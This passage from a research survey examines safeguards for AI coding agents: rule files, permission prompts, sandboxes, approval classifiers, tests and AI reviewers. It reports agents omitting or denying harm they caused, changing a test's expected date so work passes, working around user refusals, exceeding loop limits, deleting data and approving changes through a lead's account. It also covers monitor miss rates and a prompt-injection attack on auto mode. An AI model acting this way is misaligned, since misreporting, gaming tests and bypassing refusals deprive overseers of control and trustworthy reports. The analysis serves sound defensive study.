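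The agent's "confession" in several of these stories isn't reliable evidence of the cause either. Replit's agent wrote to Lemkin that it had "panicked", but a model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the cause. In 164 harmful runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the agent never named the hazard before acting. Agents also often fail to report the harm afterward. Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied it in 77 of 136 harmful runs.

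METR wants AI companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The investigators would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Such investigations would help with disputes over causes, but estimating how often agents do serious damage would also require companies to count the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

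## Which safeguards recur, and did people arrive at them independently?

Nine safeguards recur across the surveys, interviews, repositories, research workflows and incident writeups. In the table, "yes" means several people, projects or reports use a safeguard, "rare" means few do or the evidence is indirect, and a dash means the sources hardly mention it.

| Safeguard | Surveys | Interviews and observation | Public repositories | Research workflows | Incident writeups |
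|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing a plan first | Rare | Yes | Rare | Yes | – |
| Keeping tasks small | Rare | Yes | Rare | Rare | – |
| Standing rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rare |
| Running tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rare | – |
| Reading diffs | Yes | Yes | Rare | Yes | – |
| Restricting access | Yes | Yes | Rare | Yes | Yes |
| Approving risky steps | Yes | Yes | Rare | – | Yes |
| Using a second reviewer | Yes | Yes | Rare | Yes | Rare |
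| Keeping a way back | – | Rare | – | – | Yes |

Standing rules, restricted access and a second reviewer appear in every column. The incident column differs most, because people who have just lost data restrict access and set up backups but rarely write about plans or diffs.

Some of the entries are misleading on their own. Every project on GitHub already keeps its earlier versions, so developers have little reason to write a rule about keeping a way to undo changes. The "yes" for standing rules under surveys comes from Cai and colleagues, who recruited people because they had edited rule files, so that entry can't show how common such files are.

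The largest count of rule files comes from Zarzycki (2026), *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, which covered 22,854 popular and recently active GitHub projects in October 2026. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular. Among the projects with such a file, 49.7% had a rule about verifying work before declaring it done, and 48.2% had one about writing tests. Rules about keeping changes small were much rarer. Of the 1,739 files with rules on commit messages, 6.3% had a rule limiting each commit to one logical change.

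These shares are rough because language models sorted the rules by subject. Zarzycki classified 60 statements without seeing the models' answers, and the two sets of classifications matched on the specific subject only about a third of the time.

### What rarely appears

Several safeguards that would seem useful are uncommon:

- Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues log or audit what their agents do.
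- Scientists seldom run a test suite on the AI's code or ask a colleague to check it.
- Of the 2,586 rule files with instructions on writing tests, 4.9% forbid the agent to skip, weaken or delete them. In the billing example, the agent passed a test by changing the expected date.
- Enforced safeguards are rare in shared projects. For the four main tools that Galster and colleagues studied, no mechanism reached 20% of projects except rule files, Cursor's own rules and Gemini's settings.
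- Developers who revise skills mostly refine and complete the instructions. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) describes verification, recovery and security as underdeveloped.

The shortage of action logs is surprising, since an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any trace in the code. Some harnesses save a record of each session anyway, so users may have logs but rarely read them. A diff can reveal a mistake the same afternoon, while a log is mostly useful after something has gone wrong. People probably drop checks that take effort now and help only much later, if at all. If so, the popularity of logs, backups and similar precautions is a poor guide to their value.

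### Where the rules come from

If thirty people each learned from experience that an agent needs a second reviewer, their agreement would be strong evidence that agents miss things, but if they all copied one template, it would mainly show that the template was popular.

Cai and colleagues asked 99 practitioners how they create their rule files, and allowed more than one answer.

| How practitioners create rules | Share |
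|---|---|
| Have an AI generate them, then refine them | 71.7% |
| Add rules only when the AI makes mistakes | 48.5% |
| Copy them from other projects or templates and modify them | 38.4% |
| Write them from scratch for the project | 35.4% |

Adding a rule after a mistake comes closest to independent discovery. But at least 20 of the 99 respondents chose both this answer and AI generation, so many of them can't have taken the word "only" in the answer literally. The habit may also come from a vendor. Anthropic's documentation, quoted by dos Santos and colleagues, tells users to update the file when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when they repeat a correction from an earlier session. OpenAI's advice to Codex users, such as to review diffs, can spread habits in the same way. Users who follow this advice have good reasons to, but their doing so isn't independent evidence that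 it was needed.

AI-generated rules have a common origin in the prompts that vendors write. Several agents have a command, usually called /init, that uses such a prompt to make the agent inspect a project and write its first rule file. In its prompt for Codex, OpenAI asks for the project's structure, build and test commands, naming conventions, testing guidelines and pull request requirements. Two developers with no contact can both end up with a section on testing because OpenAI asked for one.

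Users often change these files later, but dos Santos and colleagues found that 24 of 100 rule files had never changed since their creation, even though work had continued on all of the projects. In Zarzycki's larger and later sample, about 18% had never changed.

Other software writes into rule files too. In 44 of the projects Zarzycki examined, the web framework Next.js had inserted a warning that its programming interfaces may differ from what the model learned in training. The warning is a real safeguard, but all 44 copies came from Next.js, so they don't show that the projects arrived at it independently.

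The amount of copying found depends on how it is measured. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of 401 repositories with Cursor rules, found that 28.7% of the lines in those rules also appeared word for word in another repository. Developers had copied rules such as "Prefer iteration and modularization over code duplication", and one source was awesome-cursorrules, a public collection of templates.

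Zarzycki found much less copying. Only 3.4% of projects with a rule file shared a paragraph with at least two other owners, and 1% had a file nearly identical to someone else's. Matching paragraphs is a stricter test than matching short lines, because long passages rarely match by chance. The low rate suggests that most of the wording is specific to each project, which fits with how much of a typical file describes local facts.

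However, neither method can detect a borrowed idea that has been reworded. Most people who copy rules also modify them, and a model can give many users the same advice in different words. A third of the projects (33.1%) showed some trace of a generator, a tool, shared text or creation by an AI, but Zarzycki warns that such traces don't establish who wrote what. The files themselves seldom help, because nearly three quarters of the instructions give no reason and only 10.8% of projects cite an incident or other evidence for any of their rules.

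### Skills spread by copying

People clearly copy skills from one another. Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026), in *GitSkills*, collected 3.8 million skill files from public GitHub repositories and found that 50.5% were exact copies of another file in the collection. Skills have no central registry, so people share them by copying folders. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) also describes copying in an online marketplace with over two million listings, where many people modify what they copy.

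In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) used the files' histories to work out who had copied from whom. People mostly copied whole catalogues at once, and almost all the copies came from a few repositories. One skill with web design guidelines reached 972 repositories through chains of up to 12 copies. But 64.2% of the repositories shared no skill with any other, so a minority did most of the copying.

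The method is better at showing how skills spread than who invented them. Some installation tools record where a skill came from, and Seddik's reconstruction matched that record in only 26.7% of cases. In most of the mismatches, it traced the skill to a large catalogue instead.

Faults also persist in copies, because only 20.9% of the copies were updated to include a later change to the original. If someone publishes a skill for reviewing code and later corrects it to catch a common error it had missed, most people who copied the skill will go on using the faulty version.

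### How much is agreement worth?

Statisticians have a standard correction for samples whose members resemble each other, such as pupils from the same school. Suppose someone collects n workflows to see whether they include a second reviewer, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The number of independent workflows that would provide as much information is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the n workflows were independent, the variance of their average would be proportional to 1/n. A correlation of ρ between workflows multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ and divides the effective sample size by the same factor.

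| Correlation ρ | Worth of 30 workflows | Worth of 1,000 workflows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

These values of ρ are illustrative, and none of the studies above measures the actual value. In a simple model where each user copies one popular template's choice about second reviewers with probability c, and otherwise decides alone, the correlation between two users is c². A ρ of 0.1 would then mean that about 32% of users follow the template, and a ρ of 0.5 that about 71% do. In practice, people copy from many templates, which lowers the correlation, but they also read the same few vendors' guides and ask the same few models for a draft, which raises it.

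The last column of the table matters most for anyone who counts rule files or skills. Any number of workflows with correlation ρ provides no more evidence than 1/ρ independent ones, which is ten at a correlation of 0.1 and two at 0.5. After the first few dozen repositories, another thousand add almost nothing. Finding people who had no contact with the common source helps more, as does a different kind of evidence, such as an incident in which the safeguard was missing.

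Correcting for copying changes what agreement proves, but not how common a safeguard is. If 900 of 1,000 workflows include a second reviewer, that count stands wherever people got the idea. A copied check can also still be useful. People who keep one after months of use have learned something about it, provided they would have noticed if it didn't work. They might not notice if a reviewer finds nothing and reports that all is well.

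### Is this just good software practice?

People can also choose the same safeguards without copying each other because they learned the same trade. Programmers were writing tests, reviewing each other's changes, keeping earlier versions and restricting access to live systems long before they had AI agents. On this view, the table shows what careful programmers do and has little to do with faults in AI tools.

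Many of the recurring rules seem to come from existing programming practice. Of the rule files with instructions on commit messages, 36.7% require Conventional Commits, a format programmers used before agents existed. Of those with rules on pull requests, 24.2% require the agent to fill in the project's own template. Many rules also repeat what a linter already enforces. Zarzycki compares rule files to onboarding documents for new colleagues.

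The scientists are perhaps the best evidence for this explanation. O'Brien and colleagues point out that scientists already tested their code informally before AI, often relying on carefully chosen plots. They now check AI-written code in much the same way. If AI errors alone determined how people check code, scientists and professional developers should have more similar habits. The comparison is imperfect because most of the scientists used chatbots and most of the developers used agents.

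*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) seems at first to show independent discovery. It describes a woman with no training in software engineering who used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice. Over six months of trial and error, she arrived at most of the safeguards in the table. She approved a plan before the agent started, kept a rulebook, ran tests, had a fresh agent review each change, tried it on a private copy of the system, kept patient data out of the agents' reach and gave the final approval herself. She also recreated old failures to see whether her tests would catch them.

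She may not have arrived at these safeguards independently, even though she hadn't learned them as a programmer. When the researchers compared her checks with four outside security references that she hadn't consulted, the checks covered 69 of the 84 items. But the references are public, and Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that the models may have learned them in training. Someone who has never read about software testing can pick up the profession's habits from an agent trained on that material. Her trial and error still shows that she needed the safeguards.

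If most of these checks are older than AI, their popularity is weaker evidence that AI tools lack something. But their age would also give us more reason to think they are sound, since programmers have used them for decades on code written by people. It is unclear whether they work the same way when an agent writes the code.

### What agents have changed

Reviewing code and keeping tasks small have become more urgent because the volume of code has grown so much. Ferris and Bonilla cite a practitioner whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. They compare this change to the arrival of compilers, which translate a program into machine instructions. When programmers could no longer check every instruction by hand, they came to rely on test suites and, much later, on compilers mathematically proven correct. Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that the comparison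 has limits, because an agent has to guess what the user meant and may change its own tests.

Standing rules have changed in form. A new colleague reads the project's guidelines once and remembers most of them, while an agent usually starts each session with no memory of the last one. A colleague told to stop after 30 attempts would also probably do so, but *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) reports that agents in a loop exceeded limits stated only in the prompt, in one case reaching 67 rounds when the limit was 30.

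The most common specific rule in Zarzycki's count is to verify work before declaring it done, and it may be the rule most shaped by how agents behave. Many developers report often seeing agents claim to have finished work that is incomplete or broken. Claude Code's built-in instructions already include running tests before declaring work done. Many projects still add their own rule, perhaps because the default isn't reliable enough. But some of their developers may not know the default exists, and others may have got the rule from an AI-written draft.

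The second reviewer may now be a fresh copy of the model that did the work. It may miss the same errors, whereas a colleague brings different knowledge and can be held responsible. An agent can also take the human reviewer's place. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* cites a study of a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to approve each change. Of the 263 changes merged into the main codebase under this rule, 71 were approved only by an agent using the technical lead's account.

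Approving risky steps has changed the most. Companies have long required someone to sign off on changes to a live system, but these changes were fairly rare and the person had time to study them. An agent can ask for permission at any point in a task, sometimes for a single command, and the user has to decide before seeing what the command does. Reading the diff afterwards won't undo the harm if the command sent an email or deleted a database.

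## Does asking a human to approve each action work?

Asking a person to approve each action works poorly when the requests are frequent and nearly all harmless. In one experiment, 1,053 testers stopped only about one dangerous command in seven. People do better when they get only a few requests, written in plain language.

### What a permission prompt shows

Products differ in what they show when they ask the user to approve an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some that ask only whether to allow the action, so the user more or less has to guess. Others explain why an action is risky, and Claude Code shows a diff before it edits a file.

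When an agent asks to run a shell command, the user usually sees the command's text, which may reveal little about its effects. In the billing example, the agent might ask to run "python billing.py", which doesn't show that the script emails every customer. Zhong and colleagues give a similar example, "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever code is in the file. An ordinary build command can also run a malicious package that reads the user's private login key. Other prompts are too long to take in. Codex asked one user to approve a dense one-line script to replace a word in a file, and offered not to ask about such replacements again.

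A sent email or a leaked key doesn't appear in a diff, so the approval prompt may be a person's only chance to stop it. Most of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues have no regular way to find out afterwards, because only 20% log or audit what their agents do.

### Careful reviewers also click through

The most common precaution in that survey was requiring approval or a warning before risky actions, which 63% of the 203 respondents do, while 53% restrict the agent's access and 50% require an extra human review of high-risk changes. Yet 64% often approve at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. That figure is high partly because it combines all seven kinds. For single kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or other outside services.

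Developers who review code carefully are not clearly more careful about approving actions. Of those who carefully review most or all agent code, 61% often approve some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. With about 100 people in each group, that gap could easily be due to chance. Developers who inspect diffs, however, are less likely to quickly approve actions that read secrets, access personal or confidential data, change production settings or run destructive commands. They may be used to looking for concrete effects, or they may just be more careful in general.

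Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident, or of a worrying practice, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The survey doesn't show that knowing about incidents makes people careless. Someone who approves a lot of actions may see more go wrong, since the question also covered things like passwords written into the code. People who use agents heavily may also hear more news and face more prompts. The link remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but they didn't measure how many prompts each person gets or how busy they are. Also, only 46 people knew of no incident or worrying practice. Still, warning developers about incidents is probably not enough to make them read prompts.

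Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to have other safeguards. The 65 respondents who work on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, reported approving actions quickly more often than the other respondents for six of the seven kinds of action.

Quick approval can be reasonable. A developer who has approved the same test command fifty times learns nothing by reading it again, and a mistake does little harm if the agent is working on a copy that the developer can throw away. Reading 200 prompts a day at ten seconds each would also take more than half an hour, nearly all of it spent on harmless commands. Wu and colleagues therefore treat approval without close review as a habit rather than a mistake. The habit becomes a problem when a harmful request looks like the harmless ones.

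### Which requests do people read?

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then ran a survey based on the interviews. Of the 115 survey respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions. The researchers recruited respondents through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong views on the subject may be overrepresented.

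Of the 107 respondents, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default (some chose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. Yet 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, many more than said they read the requests carefully. They may mean that they pay attention to the requests that seem important. 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. One interviewee, who had to click every ten seconds, thought this defeated the point of being faster.

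Many respondents would also never let an agent have sensitive data (62%), email or other personal information (59%) or administrator rights (56%), and 23% would never let it delete anything. A setting that always enforces these limits would save users from answering the same request repeatedly, and it would work even when they are tired.

Even when a user refuses a request, the agent may look for another way to do the same thing. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee thought it had found a way around the refusals. Agents are supposed to look for another route when a user blocks one, and this is often helpful. But a user who refuses to let an agent open a password file may mean that it shouldn't do anything that requires the password. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users reject either a single action or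 the whole approach. They also warn against software that learns from past approvals, because people sometimes click "allow" because they are tired or facing a deadline.

### What usage records show

Records of real sessions don't rely on people judging their own habits accurately. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code when it still asked for approval before most actions by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

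Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but users who approve each step can correct the agent by refusing. If they turn the prompts off, they will need to interrupt more often even if they watch no more closely than before. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of the time they did so because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting works for problems like these, which develop over minutes, but it would hardly have helped PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds.

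Users accept nearly every permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a rate of 93%, and the company's later announcement, from August 2026, gives 97%. A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people aren't reading the prompts. If one request in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of requests, only one percentage point less than someone who approves everything without looking.

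The announcement also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do read some of what it shows them, although rejecting a plan may just mean asking for a better one. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command.

### Do people catch dangerous requests?

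To test whether people notice a harmful request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew it was a study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Claude Code's classifier, the second model that reviews actions in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

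Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits older research showing that people notice security warnings less the more often they see them. But each tester saw only one planted dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

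The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where they had no project of their own to lose. People may be more careful at work. Anthropic also had an interest in a result that favoured its new default. Even so, the testers caught only 13.6% of the commands, so they could have caught three times as many and still missed most of them.

People did much better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of 34 people approved or refused each action.

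| | Anthropic | Yan |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,053 paid professional testers | 34 people without a software background |
| Requests | Commands in a coding task | Everyday actions in plain language |
| How many they should have refused | One per session, sometimes after 50 or more other prompts | 7 of 18 |
| Share they refused | 13.6% | 59.6% |

Yan's participants had several advantages. They saw only 18 requests, could understand them without technical knowledge, and came across something questionable at least every few minutes. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which advantage mattered most. Some of the actions Yan counted as "overreach" were also mild. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have welcomed the call. Excluding that call, participants refused 68% of the unrequested actions.

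Another group had a model approve safe actions and refer the rest to the user. The model referred all seven unrequested actions, but users approved them 46% of the time, so flagging them correctly gave no extra protection. Claude Code's auto mode normally blocks a risky action instead of referring it to the user, and lets the agent look for another way. It asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

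An agent can also stop to ask on its own. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, ran four products on 500 harmless tasks with room to overstep, such as tidying a folder that holds the only copy of some live passwords. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the other three products. The products differ in other ways too, and the tasks don't show how a hurried user would have answered the agent's questions. On matched tasks, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the request didn't state the limits and in none when it did.

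### What can replace the prompt?

Tools can ask for approval less often by deciding some requests automatically, limiting the damage an agent can do, or making that damage easy to undo.

| Alternative | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Allow and deny lists | Commands that match a known pattern | The same effect from another command, or a harmful use of an allowed one |
| Sandbox | Access beyond its limits, whatever the command | Damage to files and secrets inside those limits |
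| Classifier | Risky actions that nobody wrote a rule for | Actions it wrongly believes the user authorised, and some disguised attacks |
| Preview of effects | Changes that the text of a command doesn't reveal | Effects it can't track, and changes the reader overlooks |
| Checkpoint | Nothing in advance, but it can restore files | Sent emails, leaked secrets and changes on other systems |

### Lists and sandboxes

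An agent can get past a deny list by using a different command, as with the blocked email command in the billing example. Of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues studied, 52 involved a filter that checked a command's text but failed to detect its effect.

Allow lists tend to grow until they permit almost anything. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed a program such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A user who allows Python to avoid approving a harmless script also allows every other script the agent might write.

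Rules about consequences, such as "never spend money", would avoid some of this, but most people in Yan's experiment didn't want to commit to them. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They did worse than the people who answered every prompt, stopping only about 40% of the unrequested actions, though Yan assigned some of this group later and not at random. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They may have felt protected by the rules, but the experiment didn't test this. The 16 "never" rules worked as intended.

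A sandbox limits what an agent can do, however a command is worded and whether or not anyone is paying attention. The rebuilt incidents described earlier are the best evidence for limits of this kind, since harm occurred in just under 4% of runs with limits on the tools. But an agent can still delete the whole project from inside the sandbox. And when the sandbox blocks legitimate work, many tools offer to run the command outside it, which brings back the approval prompts. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers lead users to switch the sandbox off.

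### A model that approves actions

Unlike a list, a classifier can judge an action by what the user asked for. Claude Code's classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons through the case before making a final decision. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something.

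Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents, and the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly counted something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code.

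Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages apply only to flagged sessions. Users also chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The planted commands are better evidence because people and the classifier judged the same commands.

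In the same experiment, testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so having both check every command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 instead of 937. This suggests that asking a person to approve every command, in addition to running the classifier, would add almost nothing, though a person who sees only one request a day might do better than these testers.

Nearly all of these figures come from the company that sells the product. Programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval doesn't keep people safe, but notes that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He wants more independent confirmation, particularly for attacks hidden in text that the agent reads, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against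 three Claude models in auto mode. Less than three weeks after the announcement, Willison reported that security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that Rehberger says works 80% of the time. This finding matters most to people whose agents read material from strangers and is less relevant to ordinary accidents.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts on Anthropic's site, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who built a prototype hook before Anthropic released auto mode. The hook sent each action to a small model, which approved routine actions and passed sensitive ones to a person. He dropped it when auto mode came out. An engineer at another company uses auto mode for most work but still checks each action by hand when changing live infrastructure. Anthropic also recommends manual review for such high-stakes changes.

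### Previews and checkpoints

A preview would show which files or systems an action will change, as a diff does for an edit. Wu and colleagues propose this for future studies to test, so it isn't yet clear that it would help people make better decisions. The effects of a shell command are also hard to predict.

Zhong and colleagues avoid this by running the command first. Their experimental filesystem, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It also takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent what changed. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent treated the changes as part of the task, leaving the user to reject them at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and needed less input from the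 user. YoloFS still asks before an agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo a leak.

Checkpoints are simpler and many tools already have them, but they often cover less than users expect. Git, the program most developers use to keep earlier versions of their files, doesn't track files outside the project or files that developers set it to ignore, which are often the sensitive ones. It also stores its history in a folder that an agent can delete.

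There is little reason to ask a person to approve an action that can be undone, and most actions may be reversible. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents on its public API (the service through which other companies' software uses its models), and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, one or two of every 200 actions would be irreversible, few enough for a person to review properly. But the harness would have to identify those actions in advance, which can be difficult because a destructive command may look routine. The command that deleted PocketOS's database was an ordinary request to its hosting company.

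## Do tests and AI reviewers catch what agents get wrong?

Tests and AI reviewers catch many of agents' mistakes but miss many others. In one experiment, even the strictest AI reviewer accepted 45% of the faulty changes that had passed their tests. Adding a second AI reviewer helps less than one might expect, because models tend to miss the same mistakes.

### What a passing test establishes

A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the test's author expected. Code that passes may still fail on other inputs, and the expected result may itself be wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls additional tests one-sided evidence, because passing them shows only that no test run so far has made the patch (a set of changes to the code) fail.

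In the billing example, a passing test could mislead the user because it covered only 2027, because the agent might have based it on its own wrong guess, or because the agent had changed an expected date.

Some developers treat passing tests as proof, and a pass can reassure people even when they know the tests are incomplete. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a planted defect. The instructions warned that the checks provided covered only basic functions. When the defective code passed those checks, participants found and fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

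A failed check made participants more alert, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty.

### How often does code pass its tests and still fail?

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The benchmark counts a problem as solved if the agent's patch passes the project's tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) showed that patches can pass all of the developers' tests and still be incorrect. Other researchers have since written stronger tests for the same problems. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that, across 39 agents, the stronger tests reject 18.6%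 of the patches that had passed the original ones.

Thin tests also occur outside this benchmark. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), agents wrote new tests for 106 programming problems. For 74 of those problems, the new tests exposed faulty programs that the official tests had accepted.

The 18.6% may be too high, though, because tests can also be too strict. The stronger tests are based on the official fix, so they may require something the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Shen and colleagues used a model to examine 52 patches that they had classed as wrong. The model classified the tested behaviour as clearly required by the description for only six patches, and as not required for 32. OpenAI describes the same problem with tests from pull requests, because developers write those tests to check one specific change rather than every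 valid solution.

Agents' results fit this explanation. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), the 30 best systems solved 31% of the tasks a model had flagged for over-strict tests, and 88% of the rest. Flagged tasks tended to be harder, but the gap was still more than 50 percentage points among tasks of similar difficulty.

Even the stronger tests can miss errors. Shen and colleagues found three patches that passed them but would fail on inputs the tests didn't include. The true share of passing patches that are wrong is therefore uncertain.

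### When the agent writes the tests

An agent's own tests are even weaker evidence. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents build 73 software features in stages, gave them one specification at a time, and checked each stage with tests the agents couldn't see. In 73.8% of the stages, the agent's last run of its own tests passed. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, barely more than the 50.4% of all stages that passed them.

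Over-strict hidden tests probably don't explain this. The first author examined 60 stages in which the agent had tested every requirement and passed its own tests but failed the hidden ones. In 34, a specification explicitly stated the requirement the code violated. In the other 26, the requirement followed from the specifications or the existing code. An agent can test the right requirement but check for the wrong result, as it would have with 28 February.

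The agents' tests may have helped them find and fix errors before the last run, since agents often keep working until their tests pass. But a final pass gives the user little reason for confidence, especially if the agent has already made a mistake. After a failed stage, only 24.5% of the stages that ended with passing tests were right. The agents had usually built on faulty code without noticing, and their tests rarely rechecked earlier stages.

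The agents also tended to dismiss failing tests. In 367 stages the last test run failed, and in 321 of these the agent blamed the failure on something unrelated or an older problem. It had checked this in only 23 cases, by running the same test on the code from before the stage. Some of the dismissals were probably justified, since 45% of the stages that ended with a failing test passed the hidden tests. A user who reads an explanation like this can ask the agent to run the test on the old code.

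It is less clear how often agents change tests to fit their code. In Dhuri's experiment on rule files, agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, as expected, because the tasks asked for new tests. They never added a marker to skip a test, and their version of the tests never passed when the project's original tests failed. An agent stuck on a failing test may behave differently, as the one in the billing example did. There, running the original tests on the finished code, from a copy the agent couldn't edit, would have exposed the altered date.

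### Does it help to write the tests first?

Some developers tell an agent to write the tests before the code. The evidence that this helps is mostly indirect or anecdotal. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) draws on posts by well-known practitioners who have their agents test their work. One of them thinks AI-written tests usually aren't great, but the model almost always finds problems when it writes them in the same session as the code. This observation is about testing in general, rather than writing the tests first. In the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, rule files made agents run more tests without clearly raising their success rate.

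Writing the tests first should at least stop an agent from copying its code's output into the expected results. But an agent that has misunderstood the task will make the same mistake in its tests and its code, whichever it writes first. The twelve dates in the billing example were useful because they came from the contract. A user who can't write tests could supply a few worked cases like these and have the agent turn them into tests.

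### A fresh session or the same one?

Users can have AI review work in the session that produced it, in a fresh session of the same model, or with a different model. They can also have several reviewers check the same change. A fresh session seems better in principle than the original one, because the model doesn't see its earlier reasoning.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested AI review on 30 pieces of work, each with five planted errors. Ten of the pieces were code. Claude Opus 4.6, now an old model, did all the reviews.

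| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Once in the same session | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| A second time in the same session | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Fresh session, with the original prompt | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| Fresh session, with only the work | 27.1% | 31.5% |

Reviewing in a fresh session clearly worked better than a second review in the same session, but not clearly better than a single self-review. Song at first reported an advantage over the single self-review too, but withdrew that claim after averaging several runs and excluding one whose records could not be verified. The results therefore support opening a new session for a second review, but give only weak support for skipping the first self-review.

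The original prompt didn't help the reviewer here, but the planted errors were mostly visible in the work. The billing firm's reviewer would need the contract rule, since nothing in the code shows that 28 February is wrong.

### How many defects does an AI reviewer find?

Benchmarks for AI reviewers mostly use changes with a known defect and count how often the reviewer points it out. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified the known bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time. A review took about ten minutes and cost $2.97. Claude Opus 4.6, released a few months earlier, found 47.7%. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which owns the Copilot harness that ran the reviews.

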